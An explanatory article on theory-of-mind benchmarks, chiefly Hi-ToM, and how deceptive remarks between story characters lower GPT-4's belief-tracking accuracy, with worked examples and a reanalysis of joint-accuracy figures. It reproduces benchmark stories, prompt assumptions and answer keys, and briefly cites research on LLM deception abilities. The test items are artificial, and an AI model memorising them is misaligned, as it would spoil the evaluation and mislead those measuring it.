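# How Deceptive Statements Between Characters Reduce Language-Model Accuracy on Belief-Tracking Tasks

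## What is a belief-tracking test, and what does a lie do in one?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, know or want, and to distinguish that from what is true. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper on chimpanzees. Developmental psychologists then built tests of this ability for children, and since about 2017 computer scientists have adapted those tests for programs that answer questions about text.

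The adapted tests, called belief-tracking tasks, are short stories in which characters move objects and walk in and out of rooms, followed by questions about where one of them believes an object is. In some stories, the characters also lie to one another. In *HI-TOM*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave such stories to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, and found that its accuracy fell as the number of lies in a story rose from none to four.

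### The Sally-Anne story

In the best-known belief-tracking task, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

Sally will look in the basket, because she did not see the move. Someone who answers "the box" has given the marble's real location instead of where Sally believes it is, as most children under three do. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues devised this version in 1985. Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) recount in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* that the experimenters also ask where the marble really is and where it was at the start. These control questions are needed because a child who has lost track of the marble might still say "basket" by luck.

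In 1983, two years before the Sally-Anne test, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children two stories in which an object is moved while its owner is out. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, but 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did, according to the abstract on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page. Forgetting was a minor cause of error, since only about one in five of the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly failed to remember where the object had started.

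Wimmer and Perner's stories already included lying. Later in the story, the owner wants either to mislead a rival about where the object is or to help a friend find it. To mislead the rival, the owner has to name a place where he thinks the object is not, but the object is actually there. The lie is therefore accidentally true, and a child can predict it only by starting from what the owner believes. Of the children who had passed the first question, 85% also predicted the lie correctly.

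A good test also needs a version in which the belief is correct. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used pairs of passages that differ in whether the first character is present when the object moves. Someone who always names the starting place gets every false-belief passage right and every true-belief passage wrong, and so scores 50%. Adults reading quickly online scored about 82.7%. The best of 41 language models scored 74.5%, though these models were small by 2026 standards.

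### Orders of belief

Researchers grade the questions by order, which is the number of beliefs nested inside them. With two more characters, Ben and Carol, the marble story yields one question at each order from zeroth to fourth:

| Order | Example question |
|---|---|
| Zeroth | Where is the marble really? |
| First | Where does Sally think the marble is? |
| Second | Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is? |
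| Third | Where does Ben think Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is? |
| Fourth | Where does Carol think Ben thinks Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is? |

Perner and Wimmer tested second-order belief in 1985 with a story about an ice-cream van. Mary and John are in the park, and the ice-cream man tells them he will stay there until later in the afternoon. Mary goes home. The man then changes his mind and tells John he is leaving for the church. On the way he meets Mary and tells her too, but John does not know this. Children are asked where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream, and the correct answer is the park. Everyone in the story now knows where the van is, and the only false belief left is John's belief about what Mary believes. Six- and seven-year-olds could answer correctly.

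Language models had trouble with much simpler tests in the spring of 2023. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves, and Bob moves it to a box. The researchers asked where Bob thinks Alice will look when she returns. Two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and an earlier GPT-3, answered "the box", on the grounds that Bob had put the celery there.

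A higher-order question is not always harder. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four people who all watch a cake being moved for the last time and all know that the others are watching. A fourth-order question about the cake then has the same answer as a first-order one, and that last move is enough to answer it. Not all researchers count orders the same way. The MoToMQA benchmark includes the person answering in its count, so its sixth-level questions are third- or fourth-order by the count in the table.

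### From children's stories to generated question sets

Psychologists need only a few stories, but training and testing a program takes thousands, so computer scientists wrote scripts to generate them. They modeled this work on bAbI, a set of toy reasoning tasks that Facebook researchers released in 2016. In a typical item, Mary goes to the bathroom and then to the office, and the program must answer where she is. In 2017 Erin Grant and colleagues wrote Sally-Anne stories in the same style, with only first-order questions.

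Nematzadeh and colleagues extended this to second-order beliefs. Their script generates three kinds of story by filling fixed sentence patterns with people, objects and actions. In the first, Sally stays in the kitchen and sees Anne move the milk from the fridge to the pantry. In the second, Sally leaves before the move. In the third, Sally leaves, Anne moves the milk and goes out, and Sally comes back and sees where it is now, so Anne is wrong about what Sally believes. Each story can have four questions: where the milk was at first, where it really is, where Sally will look, and where Anne thinks Sally will look. This gives twelve combinations of story type and question.

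The answer to each of the twelve is either the object's first location or its second, so a program can do well by learning which combination goes with which location, without following anyone's beliefs. There is direct evidence that one of the programs tested, a memory network (a neural network that stores the story's sentences and looks them up), did something like this. It was less accurate on first-order questions than on second-order ones, the reverse of what happens with people. Nematzadeh and colleagues suspected that the pattern of answers was the cause. The two kinds of false-belief story had the same answer to the second-order question but different answers to the first-order one. When the researchers changed the data so that the first-order answers also matched, which made some of those answers wrong, the program's median accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

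ToMi, which Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel published in 2019, was meant to stop this by varying the order of the sentences and adding irrelevant characters and remarks. But Sclar and colleagues point out that ToMi still has only six kinds of sentence and a finite list of ways to arrange them. They trained a version of GPT-3 on 6,000 ToMi examples, and it scored 98.5% on the test questions. Because the model had learned ToMi's plots, it scored only 51%, 68% and 32% on three new sets of stories they wrote with the same kinds of sentence in new arrangements.

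They also found a problem with the answer key. In one ToMi pattern, twenty people agreed with the official answer 80% of the time when the story was about a hat and a box, but only 20% of the time when it was about an apple and a pantry. The script doesn't account for readers' knowledge that pantries are near kitchens.

Hi-ToM, He and colleagues' benchmark, descends from these sets, and its generator is adapted from Nematzadeh and colleagues' script. In the older sets, He and colleagues complained, the right answer was always one of the last two containers in the story, or one of the only two. A Hi-ToM story has five characters, about seven containers and about 26 lines on average, while a ToMi story has two containers and about nine lines. The model chooses among 15 answers, so blind guessing is right about 6.7% of the time, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*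 (2026) notes.

Hi-ToM did not fully solve the problem of the first and last locations, although He et al. considered it solved. When You et al. checked the benchmark, the right answer to a second-order question still matched either the answer to a shorter question or the object's real final location in 66.7% of cases, rising to 85.0% at fourth order. A model cannot exploit all of these matches, because nothing indicates which simpler answer is correct, but they make a right answer to a long question weaker evidence of long reasoning than it appears.

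Each Hi-ToM story comes with five questions, one for each order from zeroth to fourth, and He and colleagues score the answers in two ways. Standard accuracy is the share of individual questions answered correctly. Joint accuracy at a given order is the share of stories in which a model correctly answers the question at that order and all the lower-order ones. A model that misses only the second-order question about a story gets four out of five by the standard measure, but the joint measure counts it as correct only at orders zero and one, because success at the third and fourth orders also requires a correct second-order answer. Joint accuracy serves the same purpose as the control questions in the Sally-Anne task, and it cannot increase as the order rises.

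### What a lie adds

Sally is wrong about the marble because she missed an event. A person can also be wrong because they believed someone who said something false. Psychologists already count speech as a source of belief. The *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children* describes a false belief about location as one held by a person who "did not witness or was not informed of" a change. In the ice-cream story, what people hear is true at the time. A lie instead uses speech to give the listener a false belief.

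In a version of the Sally-Anne story with a lie, Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box, then meets Sally outside and tells her it is in the drawer. Anne knows the marble is in the box. If Sally trusts Anne, she now thinks it is in the drawer; otherwise, she still thinks it is in the basket. Anne's view of what Sally believes depends on whether Anne expects her to believe the lie. If Ben saw Sally put the marble in the basket but doesn't know about the conversation, he will assume she still thinks it is there. The lie makes three or four answers possible, including the drawer, where the marble has never been, so the shortcut of naming the marble's first or last location never gives that answer.

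A reader can tell whether Sally missed an event from whether she was in the room, but a lie requires the reader to decide whether the listener trusts the speaker, which in ordinary life is an open question. *Epistemology for Beginners*, a study of two- to five-year-olds, examines one popular view in philosophy, that the mere fact that someone has asserted something is a reason to believe it. Children do not believe everything they are told, though. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* draws on research finding that when two people contradict each other, children put more trust in the one who has been accurate before, seems more confident, has better access to the facts or is kinder.

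A benchmark must settle the matter because each question needs one correct answer. Hi-ToM uses a rule based on who left the room later, a rough proxy for who has better access to the facts.

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) shows that a lie's effect can depend on whether the listener trusts the speaker. In one task, a person asks which of two rooms holds an expensive item, and the speaker points to the wrong one, so the person will look there. In a second version, a third party has warned the person that the speaker plans a trick, so the person will look in the right room. In July 2023, GPT-4 answered 99% of the first kind correctly and 95% of the second. Hagendorff calls the second version second-order because the listener has a belief about the speaker's intentions, although the question names only one believer.

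He and colleagues had tested GPT-4 a month earlier, in June 2023, and found that it did badly on long stories with several lies. It did well on a few lines of text with one lie and two rooms, so its trouble with the long stories probably wasn't caused by a failure to understand what a lie does to a listener.

### Onlooker and addressee

A language model can encounter a false statement in two different situations, which are easy to confuse.

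In a Hi-ToM story, the characters lie to each other and the model is an onlooker. One story has the line "Aiden publicly claimed that the pear is in the blue_drawer now." The narrator reports the claim without vouching for it. A note attached to every story also states that the characters tend to lie and explains which speakers a listener will trust. The model has to use the lie as evidence of what the listeners believe. It can fail by treating the claim as a fact about the pear, or by dismissing the claim as false and failing to account for a listener who may have believed it.

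In the other situation the falsehood is addressed to the model. A user insists that a wrong date is right, or a web page that the model has looked up contains an invented figure. Here there need be no third person whose beliefs matter, and the model does well if it checks the statement and declines to rely on it. Discarding the false statement is now often the right move, where for the onlooker it can be the mistake itself. A model might be good at either task and poor at the other. (Hagendorff's later experiments put the model in yet another role, that of the liar, by asking which room it would point out to a burglar.)

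In the Hi-ToM stories, characters lie to one another, and GPT-4 reads the stories as an onlooker. Its falling accuracy reflects mistakes about what characters such as Emma and Isabella believe.

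## How are deceptive sentences written into test stories, and what answer is correct?

He et al. generated the Hi-ToM stories with a script that draws on lists of 40 characters, 30 rooms, 37 objects and 39 containers. For each story, the script picks five characters and places them in a fixed plot, in which they play a game where they have to find an object. Each round is a chapter, and a story has one to three chapters.

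At the start of a chapter, some or all of the five characters enter a room, where they can see the object, its container and one another. One at a time, each character either moves the object to another container or leaves it where it is, then walks out. Each character therefore sees everything that happens until they leave and nothing afterward, so only the last one to leave knows where the object ended up.

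Outside the room, a character can make a public claim, which everyone hears, or tell one other character something in private. He and colleagues intended the information to be false in both cases. These remarks are easy to spot because they always use the phrases "publicly claimed" and "privately told". Half of the stories have such remarks in at least one chapter, and the other half have none.

The script also scatters irrelevant sentences, or distractors, through the story, such as Benjamin losing his watch, Noah seeing a monkey, or Isabella liking the red box. The sentence about the red box is the most troublesome because the box is also one of the answer choices. In the settings that the team published on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, each line has a 10% chance of getting a distractor.

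### What the model reads

The model gets the story with numbered lines, one question, 15 answer choices and a note listing some assumptions. Each story has five questions, and each one after the first adds a name to the front of the previous question. No name appears twice in a question.

The 15 answer choices can include containers that the story never mentions, although He et al. describe them as the containers that appear in the story. In the one full prompt they print, the story is about a carrot and mentions only three of the 15. The story-writing script on Hugging Face sets up three rooms with five containers each and offers all of them as choices, even if no character goes near most of them. A model that guessed only among the containers in the carrot story would be right one time in three, compared with one time in 15 if it guessed among all the choices.

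The note at the end of the prompt contains four assumptions, which in plainer English are:

1. A character witnesses everything that happens in a room before leaving it.
2. A character can work out what another one is thinking only if the two have been in the same room or have communicated, publicly or privately.
3. All characters tend to lie, and what a character tells others does not change what that character believes. A character tends to trust someone who left the room later than they did, and everyone knows the order in which people left.
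4. Two characters who talk in private know that nobody else can hear them, and everyone knows that anyone can hear a public claim.

Under the exit-order rule, which is part of the third assumption, a character "tends" to trust someone who left later. The reason, according to He and colleagues, is that people don't know what happened after they left, so someone who stayed longer may have fresher information. The rule doesn't depend on honesty, which is odd because the same assumption begins with a warning that everyone lies. A character who took that warning seriously would trust nobody, so the rule makes sense only if the warning is for the reader and the characters are unaware of it. The word "tends" is also loose, since an answer key has to treat the rule as always true.

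### The pear story

He et al. give a one-chapter story as an example. Emma, Charlotte, Benjamin, Aiden and Isabella enter a workshop where a pear is in the red treasure chest. Emma moves the pear to the blue suitcase and leaves. Charlotte and then Benjamin leave without touching it. Aiden moves it to the blue crate and leaves. Isabella, now alone, puts it back in the red treasure chest and leaves. Aiden then publicly claims that the pear is in the blue drawer, where it has never been.

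| Character, in order of leaving | Where they last saw the pear | Where they think it is after the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Emma | blue suitcase | blue drawer |
| Charlotte | blue suitcase | blue drawer |
| Benjamin | blue suitcase | blue drawer |
| Aiden | blue crate | blue crate |
| Isabella | red treasure chest | red treasure chest |

Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin all left before Aiden, so they believe him. Aiden's own lie doesn't change what he thinks, so he still believes the pear is in the crate. He is also wrong, because he doesn't know that Isabella moved it. Only Isabella is right about where the pear is, because she put it in the chest herself. She also left after Aiden, so she has no reason to trust him.

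The lie changes three of the five first-order answers. A model that ignored the lie would answer "blue suitcase" for Charlotte, and a model that treated it as true would answer "blue drawer" for Isabella and for the zeroth-order question.

If the second-order question is where Benjamin thinks Charlotte thinks the pear is, the answer is the blue drawer. Benjamin knows that Charlotte heard the claim and that she left before Aiden, so he expects her to believe it. The answer is the same for where Isabella thinks Charlotte thinks the pear is, because Isabella knows that the claim is false but also that Charlotte will believe it. If the question is where Isabella thinks Aiden thinks the pear is, the answer is the blue crate, because she watched him put it there and leave.

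Third-order questions can be just as easy. The answer to "Where does Emma think Isabella thinks Charlotte thinks the pear is?" is again the blue drawer, because everyone heard the claim, knows who left when, and knows that the others know these things too. So if the last person named in a question is Emma, Charlotte or Benjamin, the answer is the blue drawer, however many names come before.

The carrot prompt has a fourth-order question of this kind. William, Jack, Charlotte, Noah and Hannah leave a hall in that order, with the carrot back in the red basket where it started. Charlotte then publicly claims that it is in the green envelope, and Hannah privately tells Charlotte that it is in the blue container. The question is where Charlotte thinks Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is. The answer is the green envelope, because William left before Charlotte and everyone knows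 he will believe her. Hannah's remark changes where Charlotte thinks the carrot is but doesn't affect what William thinks.

The pear story has a second deceptive sentence, in which Emma privately tells Isabella that the radish is in the red suitcase. The story doesn't mention a radish anywhere else. Isabella left after Emma and so wouldn't believe her. The story's deception count is two, but only the first deceptive sentence can affect an answer about the pear.

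### When a lie contradicts what the listener already believes

Charlotte stopped believing the pear was in the suitcase because someone told her otherwise, even though she had seen it there. Logicians have found that this kind of belief change needs its own rule. The fullest treatment is van Ditmarsch's *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), which describes how a lie changes the beliefs of everyone involved.

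Here *p* stands for "the pear is in the blue drawer" and B(Aiden, *p*) means "Aiden believes *p*". Aiden's claim that *p* is a lie if B(Aiden, not-*p*) holds when he makes it. If the lie works on Charlotte, B(Charlotte, *p*) holds afterwards. B(Aiden, not-*p*) still holds, because telling the lie does not change what Aiden believes. Van Ditmarsch leaves the intention to deceive out of this definition, although he accepts that it is part of what people mean by lying.

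Whether a statement is a lie depends only on what the speaker believes. If Aiden had named the red treasure chest, he would have unknowingly told the truth, but it would still have been a lie because he believed it was false. In van Ditmarsch's terms, a speaker is truthful when they believe what they say, even if it is false, and bluffing when they have no belief either way. Emma's remark about the radish looks like a bluff, because nothing in the story gives her any belief about a radish.

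This kind of logic represents a person's beliefs as the set of situations the person considers possible. The person believes whatever is true in all of them. The simplest way to model a listener who accepts a claim is to remove every situation in which the claim is false. Suppose a passer-by doesn't know which of the five containers in the workshop holds the pear. After Aiden claims that it is in the drawer, only that situation remains, so the passer-by believes Aiden.

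This goes wrong for Charlotte because, before Aiden's claim, she considers only one situation possible, in which the pear is in the suitcase. The claim rules out that situation and leaves her with none. A character believes whatever is true in every situation she considers possible. With no situations left, every statement trivially meets that condition, so Charlotte believes everything, including both that the pear is in the drawer and that it is not.

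Van Ditmarsch describes three ways for a listener to respond to a claim that contradicts an existing belief. A credulous listener accepts it and ends up with inconsistent beliefs. A sceptical listener accepts only what fits with existing beliefs, so a sceptical Charlotte would still think the pear is in the suitcase. A listener who revises drops the old belief and accepts the new one. Van Ditmarsch illustrates the extremes with two stories. In the film *The Invention of Lying*, a bank clerk whose screen shows a balance of $300 pays out $800 because the customer says so. The other story, a Grimm tale, is full of lies too absurd for anyone to believe.

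Hi-ToM mixes two of these. Under its exit-order rule, Charlotte, Emma and Benjamin revise their beliefs, while Isabella behaves like a sceptic.

Revising a belief also requires choosing a new one. The logic ranks situations by how plausible the person finds them, and when a claim rules out the top-ranked situation, the person adopts the most plausible one that fits the claim. For Charlotte, this would be a situation in which someone moved the pear to the drawer after she left. Hi-ToM's assumptions don't specify who moved it or who was watching, though some of the questions depend on these details.

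### Where the rules run out

There are 20 possible second-order questions about the pear, since each of the five characters can be thinking about any of the other four. Thirteen have a single answer under the assumptions in the prompt. In the other seven, the character being thought about is Aiden or Isabella, and a careful reader could defend two answers to each question.

One of the seven is where Aiden thinks Isabella thinks the pear is. In their paper, He and colleagues assume that speakers believe all their listeners trust them. They state this about two characters, Alex and Sally, but it presumably applies generally. Under that assumption, Aiden thinks he has fooled Isabella, and the answer is the blue drawer. But the prompt leaves out the assumption and includes a statement that everyone knows the exit order. Aiden therefore knows that Isabella left after him and should expect her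 not to believe him. He also knows that she was in the room when he put the pear in the crate. From the prompt alone, the blue crate is the better answer.

A liar can reasonably misjudge a listener. In one of van Ditmarsch's examples, Anne and Bill each have a whole number, and both know that the two numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne lies, "I know your number." Bill sees through the lie because he knows that she has 2 or 4, and she couldn't work out his number from either. Anne couldn't have foreseen this, because as far as she knew, Bill might have had 1, and then he could have believed her and wrongly concluded that she had 0. Aiden's misjudgment can't be explained this way, because he knows exactly what Isabella saw up to the moment he left.

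Three more of the seven are about what Emma, Charlotte or Benjamin thinks Aiden thinks. Take Charlotte. According to van Ditmarsch, a listener who falls for a lie also believes that the speaker meant it, which makes the answer the blue drawer. But the prompt also includes the assumption that what characters say does not affect what they believe. A model that followed this to the letter might decide that Charlotte has learned nothing about Aiden's beliefs. She would then assume that he still thinks the pear is in the blue suitcase, where it was when she last saw him. The drawer makes more sense. Charlotte trusts Aiden because he may have newer information, and she can hardly do that while thinking that he himself believes the pear is somewhere else. (Aiden really thinks it is in the crate, but she has no way of knowing that.)

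The last three are about what the same early leavers think Isabella thinks. Charlotte knows that Isabella won't believe Aiden. If nothing else matters, Charlotte should guess that Isabella thinks the pear is in the blue suitcase, where the two of them last saw it together. But if Charlotte believes Aiden, she presumably thinks he saw the pear in the drawer before he left. Isabella was still in the room then, so Charlotte would conclude that Isabella saw it there too and believes it is there without having to trust Aiden. This is the same gap in the revision rule, because the answer depends on how Charlotte imagines the pear got into the drawer.

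Longer questions can depend on any of these choices. For example, to answer where Emma thinks Aiden thinks Isabella thinks the pear is, the reader has to decide whether Aiden expects Isabella to believe him and how much Emma knows about what Aiden and Isabella saw.

Other gaps appear in longer stories. Some characters never enter the room in a given chapter, so the exit-order rule does not apply to them. The released script has them believe whatever they hear, which is sensible, but the prompt does not include this rule. A character may also leave first in one chapter and last in the next, and the assumption about who left "the room" later does not specify which room. Any program that solves these stories needs its own rules for these cases. For example, *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses task-specific rules for how a claim changes a character's belief.

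### What the released generator does

The story generator's code is public on Hugging Face's *Hi-ToM_Dataset* page. It tracks the correct answers in tables defined in Hugging Face's *Hi-ToM_Dataset / oracle.py*. For each object, the tables have 5 entries for what each character believes, 25 for what each character thinks each character believes, 125 for third-order beliefs and 625 for fourth-order beliefs, or 780 in all. The code answers a question by looking up the matching entry.

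The four tables are separate, so a change to what Charlotte believes does not automatically change what Isabella thinks Charlotte believes. The script has to update every affected entry whenever someone moves the object or speaks. The tables guarantee one official answer to each question, even where the assumptions in the prompt support two, but the answers may still contradict each other. He et al. also checked the stories, questions and answers by hand for consistency.

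For each public claim, the script gives one list of the characters who hear it and another of those who believe it. When all five characters have been in the room and the fourth to leave makes the claim, the first three to leave believe it, as in the pear story. These lists are consistent with either answer to the question of what Aiden thinks Isabella thinks.

The released script can't have generated the pear story, though. It uses the same object in every remark within a chapter, so it couldn't produce Emma's line about the radish. It also sends all the characters to a waiting room before they talk, which doesn't happen in the pear story. The carrot story fits one of the script's patterns exactly. He and colleagues probably used more than one version of the script, so some of what follows may not apply to every story they tested.

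In both stories, the last character to leave puts the object back where it started. This follows from how the released script assigns containers. Each room has five, and in a chapter with five characters, the first four each have a different new container to move the object to. If the fifth character moves the object, it goes back to the original container, so the object's real location is also the first container to appear in the chapter.

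The script doesn't make sure that a lie is false. For most remarks it picks one of the room's five containers at random, so about one in five of these is true by accident. About as often, a speaker names the place where they believe the object is, which van Ditmarsch would count as truthful even if the object has since moved. Other remarks are true on purpose. In five of the script's 14 conversation patterns, the last character to leave privately tells someone where the object really is. The questions can still be answered, because the answers depend on who believes a remark and not on whether it is true. But a count of deceptive sentences may include some honest ones.

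Many of the remarks may also be irrelevant to the questions. In the released script, all five questions are about the object in the first chapter. For each later chapter, the script picks one of three rooms at random and then one of the two objects in that room, so it returns to the first object only one time in six. Otherwise, the model has to read the lies in that chapter, but they don't affect the answer. A chapter contains at most two remarks, so a story with three or four must have some in later chapters.

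The data released by He et al. label each story only as having deception or not, and do not include the deception count. Anyone redoing the count has to search the stories for "publicly claimed" and "privately told", then check each remark against the object's real location and the object in the question.

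## How much did accuracy fall as deceptive sentences were added?

In June 2023, He and colleagues tested four models on the Hi-ToM stories. Two came from OpenAI: GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 that could read longer texts, and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The others were Claude-instant, a fast and cheap model from Anthropic, and Guanaco 65B, an open model made by further training Meta's LLaMA. The test was zero-shot, which means that the prompts contained no worked examples. (The paper appeared that December with Yufan Wu's name first, so later papers usually cite it as Wu et al.)

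Each model received every question twice. One prompt asked only for the best of the 15 choices. The other used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning step by step. With 120 stories and five questions per story, each model received 1,200 prompts. Oddly, the one chain-of-thought prompt that He and colleagues print tells the model to give its answer first and then explain it, so the written reasoning comes too late to shape the answer.

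### Stories with and without lies

The simplest comparison is between the stories with deception and the stories without it. These are the standard accuracies, pooled over all five orders:

| Model | Reasoning steps requested | Without deception (%) | With deception (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | no | 60.42 | 55.81 | 4.61 |
| GPT-4-32k | yes | 64.04 | 55.72 | 8.32 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | no | 28.67 | 26.33 | 2.34 |
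| GPT-3.5-turbo | yes | 35.67 | 35.33 | 0.34 |
| Claude-instant | no | 49.33 | 42.00 | 7.33 |
| Claude-instant | yes | 52.33 | 40.33 | 12.00 |
| Guanaco 65B | no | 33.33 | 33.33 | 0.00 |
| Guanaco 65B | yes | 35.00 | 26.99 | 8.01 |

Accuracy was lower on the stories with deception in seven of the eight rows, and the average gap was about five points. Some of the gaps are tiny. If each percentage is out of 300 questions, GPT-3.5-turbo with reasoning steps got 107 right without deception and 106 right with it. (Some of GPT-4's answers may be missing from the count, since none of its four percentages matches a whole number of answers out of 300.)

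Guanaco's tie without reasoning steps is poor evidence that deception didn't reduce Guanaco's accuracy, because the reported results conflict. In their appendix, He and colleagues describe its accuracy in that condition as around 50% at every order, which cannot average out to the table's 33.33%. Either the table or the description must be wrong.

Asking for reasoning steps raised every model's accuracy on the stories without deception, by 1.67 to 7 points. On the stories with deception, it helped only GPT-3.5-turbo, which gained 9 points. Guanaco lost 6.34 points, Claude-instant lost 1.67, and GPT-4 lost 0.09, which is less than the effect of a single answer. The gap between the two kinds of story therefore widened for three of the four models. This comparison is not fully reliable, though, because You et al. found that 138 of the 600 questions have different official answers in their plain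 and chain-of-thought versions.

Most of this experiment can no longer be repeated exactly. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4-32k for shutdown on June 6, 2025, according to a notice quoted in *Open AI model gpt-4-32k-0314 can not be accessed*, a thread on its developer forum. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists a later version of GPT-3.5-turbo for shutdown on October 23, 2026. Anthropic deprecated Claude-instant 1.1 in September 2024, according to its *Model Deprecations* page. Guanaco is the exception, because anyone can download it.

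### From no lies to four

For GPT-4 alone, He and colleagues also sorted the stories by deception count, the number of deceptive sentences in a story. They then plotted joint accuracy, the stricter of their two measures. Between stories with no deceptive sentences and stories with four, joint accuracy fell by:

- 32% for first-order questions
- 18.1% for second-order questions
- 16% for third-order questions
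- 11% for fourth-order questions

Each of the four numbers, including 32% and 18.1%, is the total fall in accuracy from zero lies to four for questions of one order. They are not the drops caused by each successive lie, so they can't be added together, and they don't show whether the first lie reduced accuracy more than the fourth.

He and colleagues also don't say whether "%" means percentage points or a percentage of the starting score. The difference is large when the starting score is low. If fourth-order joint accuracy had started at 25%, for example, a drop of 11 percentage points would leave 14%, while a drop of 11% of the starting score would leave about 22%.

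You and colleagues do not say in the text or the caption which of the two prompts produced these results. The sample is also small, because they found claims in only 45 of the 120 stories, and those 45 are divided among the different deception counts.

### Why the overall gap is so much smaller

GPT-4's standard accuracy was only 5 to 8 points lower on stories with deception, but its first-order joint accuracy fell by 32 points as deceptive sentences were added. The 5-to-8-point gap hides much of the effect because it averages stories with one lie together with stories with four. It also averages over all five questions about each story, including the zeroth-order question, whose correct answer a lie never changes.

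A small fall in overall accuracy can include a much larger fall on some questions. As a hypothetical example, suppose that each lie lowers GPT-4's accuracy on first-order questions by 8 points and doesn't affect its other answers, and that stories with one, two, three and four lies are equally common. First-order accuracy then falls by 8, 16, 24 and 32 points respectively, an average of 20. Because only one question in five is first-order, overall standard accuracy falls by just 4 points, which is close to the 4.61 points in the table.

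The size of the drop also depends on how accuracy is measured. In this example, standard accuracy on second-, third- and fourth-order questions doesn't change. Joint accuracy at those orders can still fall, because it also counts each extra first-order mistake against the higher-order questions about the same story.

It isn't obvious which measure is fairer. A similar dispute arose over whether language models suddenly gain new abilities as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement looked gradual. But partial credit can also be misleading, according to the survey. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 when adding 4237 and 5487 has only one digit wrong, but it is off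 by 7,000.

Standard accuracy on Hi-ToM has the same weakness. A model can get full credit for correctly answering where Benjamin thinks Charlotte thinks the pear is while being wrong about where Charlotte thinks it is, in which case the correct answer may well be luck. Joint accuracy removes that credit, but a single mistake on the zeroth-order question makes all five answers count as wrong.

### Why the drops shrink at higher orders

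GPT-4's joint accuracy fell by 32 for first-order questions and by 11 for fourth-order ones. Joint accuracy would produce smaller drops on higher-order questions even if GPT-4 coped no better with lies there, so we can't conclude from these figures that lies interfere mainly with simple questions.

The measure comes from ToMi, a question set introduced by Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019) in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*. They asked six questions about each story and counted the story as correct only if all six answers were right. They wanted to catch programs that got better at questions about beliefs by getting worse at questions about reality. The best of the three neural networks they tested answered 90.6% of the questions correctly, but it got all six answers right for only 66.8% of the stories.

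If the network's errors were independent, it would have got all six questions right in at most 0.906⁶, or about 55%, of the stories. That second number is higher, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in certain stories. For the same reason, multiplying GPT-4's standard accuracies at each order won't give its joint accuracy.

What does work is to multiply conditional accuracies. Let c₀ be the share of stories in which the model answers the zeroth-order question correctly. Let c₁ be the share of *those* stories in which it also answers the first-order question correctly, c₂ the share of the remaining stories in which it also gets the second-order question right, and so on. Joint accuracy at order k is then

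J(k) = c₀ × c₁ × … × cₖ

This is exact whether or not the errors are independent. Anything that lowers c₁ therefore lowers joint accuracy by the same proportion at the first order and every higher order.

In an invented example, a model's joint accuracy without lies is 95% at first order, 65% at second, 40% at third and 25% at fourth. Adding four lies cuts the first-order figure to 63% but doesn't change how often the model gets each later question right when it has answered all the earlier ones correctly. In stories where it gets the zeroth- and first-order questions right, it still gets the second-order question right 68% of the time.

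| Order | Joint accuracy without lies (%) | Joint accuracy with four lies (%) | Drop in the example (points) | Drop reported for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95 | 63 | 32 | 32 |
| Second | 65 | 43 | 22 | 18.1 |
| Third | 40 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Fourth | 25 | 17 | 8 | 11 |

The drops shrink at higher orders much as the reported ones do, but each order loses about a third of its starting score. The fourth-order drop is smallest only because its starting score was lowest. GPT-4 also had less accuracy to lose at higher orders, since He and colleagues report that its joint accuracy fell from nearly perfect at zeroth order to nearly zero at fourth.

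The drops could shrink at higher orders even if lies did extra damage at the highest order. Suppose that in the example, four lies also lower accuracy on the fourth-order step, so the model gets 50% of the remaining stories right instead of 62.5%. Fourth-order joint accuracy then falls by 12 points, from 25% to about 13%. This is nearly half of the original score, but it is still the smallest of the four drops.

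The example is one of many patterns that would roughly match He and colleagues' result. The shrinking drops are therefore not evidence that higher-order reasoning resists deception, and they don't show that lies harm only the first-order step.

The formula also suggests that He and colleagues probably used the ambiguous "%" sign to mean percentage points. If the reported drops were instead percentages of the starting scores, first-order joint accuracy would keep 68% of its original value and second-order joint accuracy 81.9%. Since second-order joint accuracy is first-order joint accuracy multiplied by c₂, c₂ would have to be about 20% higher in stories with four lies. That would mean lies made GPT-4 *better* at the second-order question once it had got the first-order one right. The third- and fourth-order steps would also have improved slightly. This could still happen if GPT-4 passed the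 first-order question only in the easiest of the four-lie stories.

Part of the 32-point fall may come from mistakes on zeroth-order questions, which are about where the object really is, rather than from mistakes about anyone's beliefs. Each such mistake lowers joint accuracy at all the higher orders. He and colleagues left zeroth-order questions out of the graph because a lie doesn't change the object's location, but it can change a model's answer if the model takes the lie as fact. With chain-of-thought prompting, the models did best on zeroth-order questions in stories where the characters didn't talk to one another. For GPT-4, zeroth-order mistakes probably account for little of the fall, because it answered nearly all of these questions correctly.

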